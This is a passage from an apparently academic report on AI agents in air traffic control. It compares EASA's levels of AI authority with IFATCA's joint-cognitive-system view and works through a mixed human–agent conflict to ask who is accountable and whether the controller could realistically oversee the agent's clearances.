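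An agent could pass every exam and still climb one aircraft in a conflict just as the controller climbs the other. In the exams, nobody else gives clearances to the aircraft in its sector, so it never has to find out what another person intends or make its own plans clear in time. An agent with average exam grades might be a better partner than one with top grades if it waits when a controller has already started to solve a conflict.

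The twin would allow a direct test of this, because controllers and agents can act in the same simulation. In an exam exercise, an instructor could handle half the aircraft and the agent the other half. Some of the instructor's radio clearances could enter the system late. The researchers could then look at conflicts between an instructor's aircraft and an agent's aircraft, and count how many both tried to solve and how many neither solved. They could also count how often the agent's actions surprised the instructor.

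An earlier Bluebird trial came closer to this than the exams did. Karp and Iannotta report that an agent controlled recorded traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while controllers handled the sector above it. The Turing Institute called the results "promising", but Karp and Iannotta give no measurements. The agent and the controllers also still worked in separate sectors.

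## Who holds authority under EASA's levels of AI and the controllers' guidance

Project Bluebird left open whether an agent should control traffic or only recommend clearances. The answer affects how much evidence regulators should demand and whom they hold to account. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, sorts AI systems into levels by how much authority people give them. IFATCA, the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations, wants to drop such levels and treat the controller and her equipment as one system.

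### From assistance to unsupervised automation

EASA's concept paper of March 2024 describes three levels of AI, each in two parts. The descriptions in this table are EASA's. The examples apply them to aircraft B, which is heading for a conflict with aircraft A at flight level 360.

| Level | EASA's description | What could happen to B |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | "Human augmentation" | The machine highlights the conflict |
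| 1B | "Human cognitive assistance in decision and action selection" | It suggests climbing B, and the controller sends the clearance |
| 2A | "Human and AI-based system cooperation" | It climbs B as part of the controller's plan, and she can override it |
| 2B | "Human and AI-based system collaboration" | It and the controller exchange intentions and agree that B will move, and it climbs B |
| 3A | "The AI-based system makes decisions and performs actions, safeguarded by the human" | It climbs B, and a person at a distance can step in |
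| 3B | "The AI-based system makes non-supervised decisions and performs non-supervised actions" | It climbs B with nobody watching |

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also listed a Level 0, for systems that process information without interacting directly with a user or being linked to a decision. EASA's levels stop at 3, so they do not match those in SESAR's roadmap, whose target is level 4.

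At Level 1, the user makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, the system may choose and carry out actions, but the user keeps "full oversight and override capability" at all times. At Level 3, the system has full authority.

Bluebird's agent Mallard would be at Level 1B if the controller reviewed and sent each clearance herself. The Swedish assistant DEMA would be at Level 1 if it did nothing when a timer ran out, and at Level 2 if it acted.

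The difference between 2A and 2B is less obvious. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of EASA's new draft concept paper of June 2026, explains that at 2A the machine helps the user reach her own goal. At 2B, the user and the machine pursue a shared goal, share situation awareness and communicate as teammates would.

A shared goal is the less useful half of this test, because the controller and the agent can both want A and B separated and still climb both aircraft to level 370. Shared awareness and communication would prevent this only if the agent knew that the controller intended to climb A. AISA, CODA and Mallard all lacked information about the controller's plans, so a service provider that called any of them level 2B would be claiming an ability that the system's designers have not demonstrated.

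ERASMUS does not fit any of the levels. Its solver sent speed orders to pilots, which goes beyond Level 1, but the controller could not see these orders and so lacked the full oversight that Level 2 requires. Nobody had deliberately given the system full authority either.

For Level 3, mefby reports that the draft proposes two kinds of oversight: remote oversight, in which a person intervenes only when the system alerts her, and delegated oversight, in which an independent technical system replaces the human overseer. Both are meant to satisfy Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that this article requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems. Delegated oversight could therefore satisfy it only if a person still supervises the independent system in a meaningful way, even though that system may well catch errors faster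 than a person.

### The same clearance from a different kind of machine

EASA's levels describe what a machine does, but its guidance applies only to machines built in certain ways. The 2024 paper covers machine learning, mostly supervised learning, and leaves reinforcement learning for later. It therefore does not cover Bluebird's reinforcement-learning agent or the program behind MAHALO's optimised advisories.

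EASA's June 2026 consultation draft adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (EASA, 2026). Symbolic AI draws conclusions from a store of explicit knowledge. According to mefby, EASA distinguishes it from traditional programs in which people wrote every rule and can trace each result to a specific rule. AISA's reasoning engine looks like symbolic AI. Hawk, which follows experts' rules, may count as a traditional program.

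Engineers have good reason to treat these systems differently, because they can test a written rule against its specification, while a neural network's behaviour also depends on its training data. But the division of authority is the same for both. Whether Hawk or a neural network climbs B just as the controller climbs A, she faces the same conflict and needs the same information to solve it. A provider should therefore decide who may act, and when, for every agent, including those outside EASA's guidance on AI.

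The 2024 paper also limits how critical a learned component may be. Air traffic software has software assurance levels (SWALs), of which SWAL 1 is the most demanding. EASA said it would at first accept no supervised-learning components at SWAL 1 or 2, and would accept unsupervised learning only at SWAL 4. The required level depends on each system's safety assessment. An agent that sends clearances by itself could easily need a more demanding level than a tool that only highlights conflicts, so this limit may restrict Level 2 systems more than the definition of Level 2 does.

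mefby describes a proposal in the new draft to lower the required assurance level by one step if an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. Developers could gather evidence in "shadow operations", but as in Bluebird's planned live trial, the agent would not share traffic with a controller.

### What is binding in October 2026

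None of EASA's documents on AI levels is a binding rule by itself:

| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 2 | March 2024 | Guidance |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Proposal for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Draft guidance; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act | In force since 1 August 2024 | Law, with obligations that apply in phases |

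Guidance can still become binding for a particular company. EASA may refer to the concept paper in documents it draws up for an individual certification project. In its 2023 AI roadmap, EASA said it was already applying its first two concept papers through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular product. An applicant may therefore have to meet objectives that are not yet in any general rule.

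The AI Act affects aviation through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. EASA's proposal of November 2025 responds to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* called it the first step of a rulemaking task. In the terms of reference for that task, EASA lists the regulations on air traffic services and controller licensing, so new rules could affect both the equipment a centre may use and the training a controller needs. Until any new rules apply, a provider that introduces an agent still has to comply with the existing regulations in both areas.

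The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal work on AI later than EASA, in about 2022. It started from individual applications, whereas EASA wanted general guidance first. A company submits a specific system, and the FAA works through the open questions in an issue paper, a procedure defined in its advisory circular AC 20-166A. The difference is smaller in practice because EASA also sets conditions project by project. The American approach ties requirements to a real system but gives controllers and providers less advance guidance on what the regulator will expect. The FAA also runs most American air traffic control, so the organisation that would use an agent there is part of the same agency as its regulator.

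### IFATCA's case against levels

IFATCA's position comes from a small working group that included controllers and the federation's representatives to EASA and SESAR. The group met 36 times and presented its text at the federation's annual conference in April 2024, according to IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group* (2024). The text is non-binding advice for member associations, regulators and service providers.

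IFATCA's *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024) uses the concept of a joint cognitive system from the researchers Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, which treats a person and her technology as one unit that does a job. On this view, what matters is how well the whole unit performs, and it makes little sense to divide the work into a human share and a machine share. The paper therefore recommends abandoning automation levels and replacing the word "automation" with "technology".

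IFATCA objects to levels mainly because they treat the person and the machine as separate and because they make removing the person look like the natural end point. Its example is a SESAR scale whose last stage is full automation of a sequence of actions. The criticism fits SESAR's roadmap well, because the roadmap attaches target dates to its levels. It is less fair to EASA's levels, because a regulator can use them to ask for more evidence for a Level 3 system without wanting anyone to build one.

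These objections rest on the argument that a machine can work alone only if somebody controls everything that may happen to it. Nobody can do this in aviation, because weather, traffic and technical failures combine in ways that designers did not foresee. Controllers deal with such situations partly by improvising. Stricter procedures would reduce the uncertainty but leave less flexibility in bad weather. IFATCA also cites Bainbridge's point that designers leave the operator an arbitrary set of tasks, and concludes that the controller should take an active part in controlling traffic at all times.

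IFATCA therefore calls for designers and controllers to develop technology together, and says the controller must know what the machine is doing. A project should begin by stating why the technology is needed, then identify which of the controllers' skills it affects, study how they think while they work, and test the result. IFATCA also warns that a design meant mainly to save money can remove the margins people need when something unexpected happens.

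The argument is strong against a design in which the agent handles all routine traffic and the controller gets only the cases where it fails. It is weaker against the parallel arrangement that de Rooij and colleagues favour, in which the controller keeps some ordinary flights and so stays in practice. The need for someone who can deal with surprises does not mean that the controller must help solve every conflict.

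IFATCA also goes too far when it writes that replacing human functions with technology people do not fully understand leads to a gradual and irretrievable loss of control. The flow managers in TAPAS trusted an automatic delay program whose workings they could not see. They worked a day ahead, and a controller with minutes to act has more reason to expect an explanation, but their case shows that people can use a machine sensibly without fully understanding it. Giving the controller the last word is not always safer either, since pilots must follow TCAS when it conflicts with the controller's instructions.

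EASA and IFATCA agree more about the controller's working conditions than their language suggests. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA accepted that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and told authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. IFATCA has little reason to object to that question. But a regulator needs stated limits and tests that a product can fail before it can approve a system, not just a promise of "joint thinking" from the designers. Levels of AI help the regulator decide how demanding those tests should be.

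### A delegated flight in a mixed conflict

Suppose a provider lets an agent control delegated flights, and the controller has delegated flight B and kept flight A. The agent may send clearances to B without asking her, and she can override them or take B back. Under EASA's definitions, this is Level 2. It is Level 2A if the agent works to carry out her plan for the sector, and Level 2B if the two also share their understanding of the traffic and exchange intentions.

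The EASA level gives the controller final authority but does not specify whether she or the agent should act first. The two could order the climbs that bring A and B into conflict at flight level 370 without either exceeding their authority. The provider therefore needs a further rule, for example that an agent may not start solving a mixed conflict until the controller has assigned it.

If A and B then lose separation, EASA's text implies that the controller is accountable, since the user at Level 2 "consistently remains accountable for the operations". IFATCA instead describes a joint human responsibility that covers the controller, the supervisor, the designer, decision makers and politicians. It rejects the idea of a purely technical failure because people build and use every machine, so in its view the sensible question is how to divide responsibility among people.

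Both answers need to be more precise. "Accountable" may mean that the controller has a duty to keep the aircraft apart, that her employer may discipline her, or that a court may hold her liable. Having a duty to act now does not necessarily make her to blame for a clearance she could not have prevented. IFATCA's list is so long that anyone on it could claim that someone else was responsible.

### Could she have checked?

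Gaube and colleagues, writing about oversight of AI in general, argue that a person can intervene only if she understands that action is needed and has the means to take it. If an organisation makes her responsible without giving her the ability to prevent harm, its human control is an illusion.

The timeline used earlier for A and B allows us to apply this test. The agent climbs B at 1:10, the controller climbs A by radio at 3:00, and separation is lost at 9:54 unless somebody acts again. What she can answer for depends on the display and on what she entered in the computer:

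| Situation | First usable sign of the problem | Time left before loss of separation |
|---|---|---|
| Her screen highlights B's new clearance at once | 1:10 | 8 minutes 44 seconds |
| Her screen does not show it, but she enters A's clearance at 3:20 and the near-term alert works | 3:54 | 6 minutes |
| She does not enter A's clearance, and only the short-term alert warns her | 7:54 | 2 minutes |

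If the screen highlighted B's clearance, the controller had almost two minutes to notice the climb before she cleared A to the same level. It is fair to hold her responsible for missing it, unless other work prevented her from looking. If her screen showed nothing, she could not have checked, and the provider or the designer decided to hide the clearance. She still has a duty to solve the conflict once the alert appears, and six minutes is normally enough time to do so.

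When only the short-term alert warns the controller, she is partly at fault because she did not enter the clearance. But a provider knows that controllers sometimes enter radio clearances late or forget to enter them, so it should not introduce an agent that is safe only if they always enter them on time.

Two minutes may also be too short for an override to work. Suppose the controller needs 30 seconds to understand the problem and 10 to give the instruction by radio, the pilot takes 10 seconds to respond, and B needs 40 seconds to descend 1,000 feet at 1,500 feet a minute. That takes 90 seconds, which leaves 30 to spare. If another call occupies her for the first 40 seconds, the total rises to 130 and she fails. By data link she might fail even without the interruption. Pilots took an average of 104 seconds to handle a message in the ERASMUS cockpit trial, which would use up most of the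 two minutes, though they would presumably handle an urgent message faster.

A controller cannot reasonably be held responsible for failing to check an agent's action when she had neither the time nor the information to do it. If a provider's safety assessment counts her as the safeguard against a bad clearance, the provider has to show that she can usually catch one in time. EASA reasons similarly about AI tools used by approved organisations. A tool may need no separate qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but it should be qualified if they rely on that output in safety-related work without such verification. The five-second veto in CODA's first design is hard to describe as full and independent verification.

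EASA's definition of Level 2 supports the same conclusion, although EASA does not draw it. Under the definition, the user is accountable but also has full oversight and can override the system at any time. A provider that does not give the user full oversight cannot rely on the user's accountability alone. Calling such a system "Level 2" would misclassify it and be unfair to the controller.

### Dividing responsibility among controller, provider and regulator

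Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers, which fit air traffic control fairly well. The first is monitoring individual actions in real time, which the controller can do. The second is looking for patterns over weeks and correcting the system. Only the provider, together with the manufacturer, can do this, because one controller will not learn that an agent has climbed aircraft into the same kind of conflict on five other shifts. The third is enforcing the rules, which is the regulator's job.

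The Überlingen report shows why it is still useful to list everybody involved. An inquiry that looked only at the controller's last instruction would have missed the night staffing and the contradictory TCAS rules, which people other than the controller could correct. However, an accident inquiry finds causes, and a court still has to decide who is liable under national law.

Providers legitimately object that they cannot have both the extra capacity an agent offers and a controller who answers for each of its clearances. The agent adds little capacity if the controller must check every clearance, but if she does not check them, she is only nominally accountable.

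One option is to define in advance what the agent may do with a delegated flight. The provider would be responsible for the agent's actions within those limits, and the manufacturer for defects in the agent. The controller would be responsible for which flights she delegates, for her own clearances, and for responding to warnings that arrive in time for her to act. The regulator would have to check that the limits are realistic before approving the arrangement.

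The rule that suspends a controller's responsibility while a pilot follows TCAS is a partial precedent for giving an agent responsibility for a flight, but the Zurich controller did not know that the rule had taken effect. An agent that takes over responsibility would have to show the controller when that responsibility starts and ends.

Responsibility at Level 3 is still an open question. In September 2026, EASA said that authorities should ask applicants, among other questions, who remains responsible for the decision or action in the case of advanced automation.
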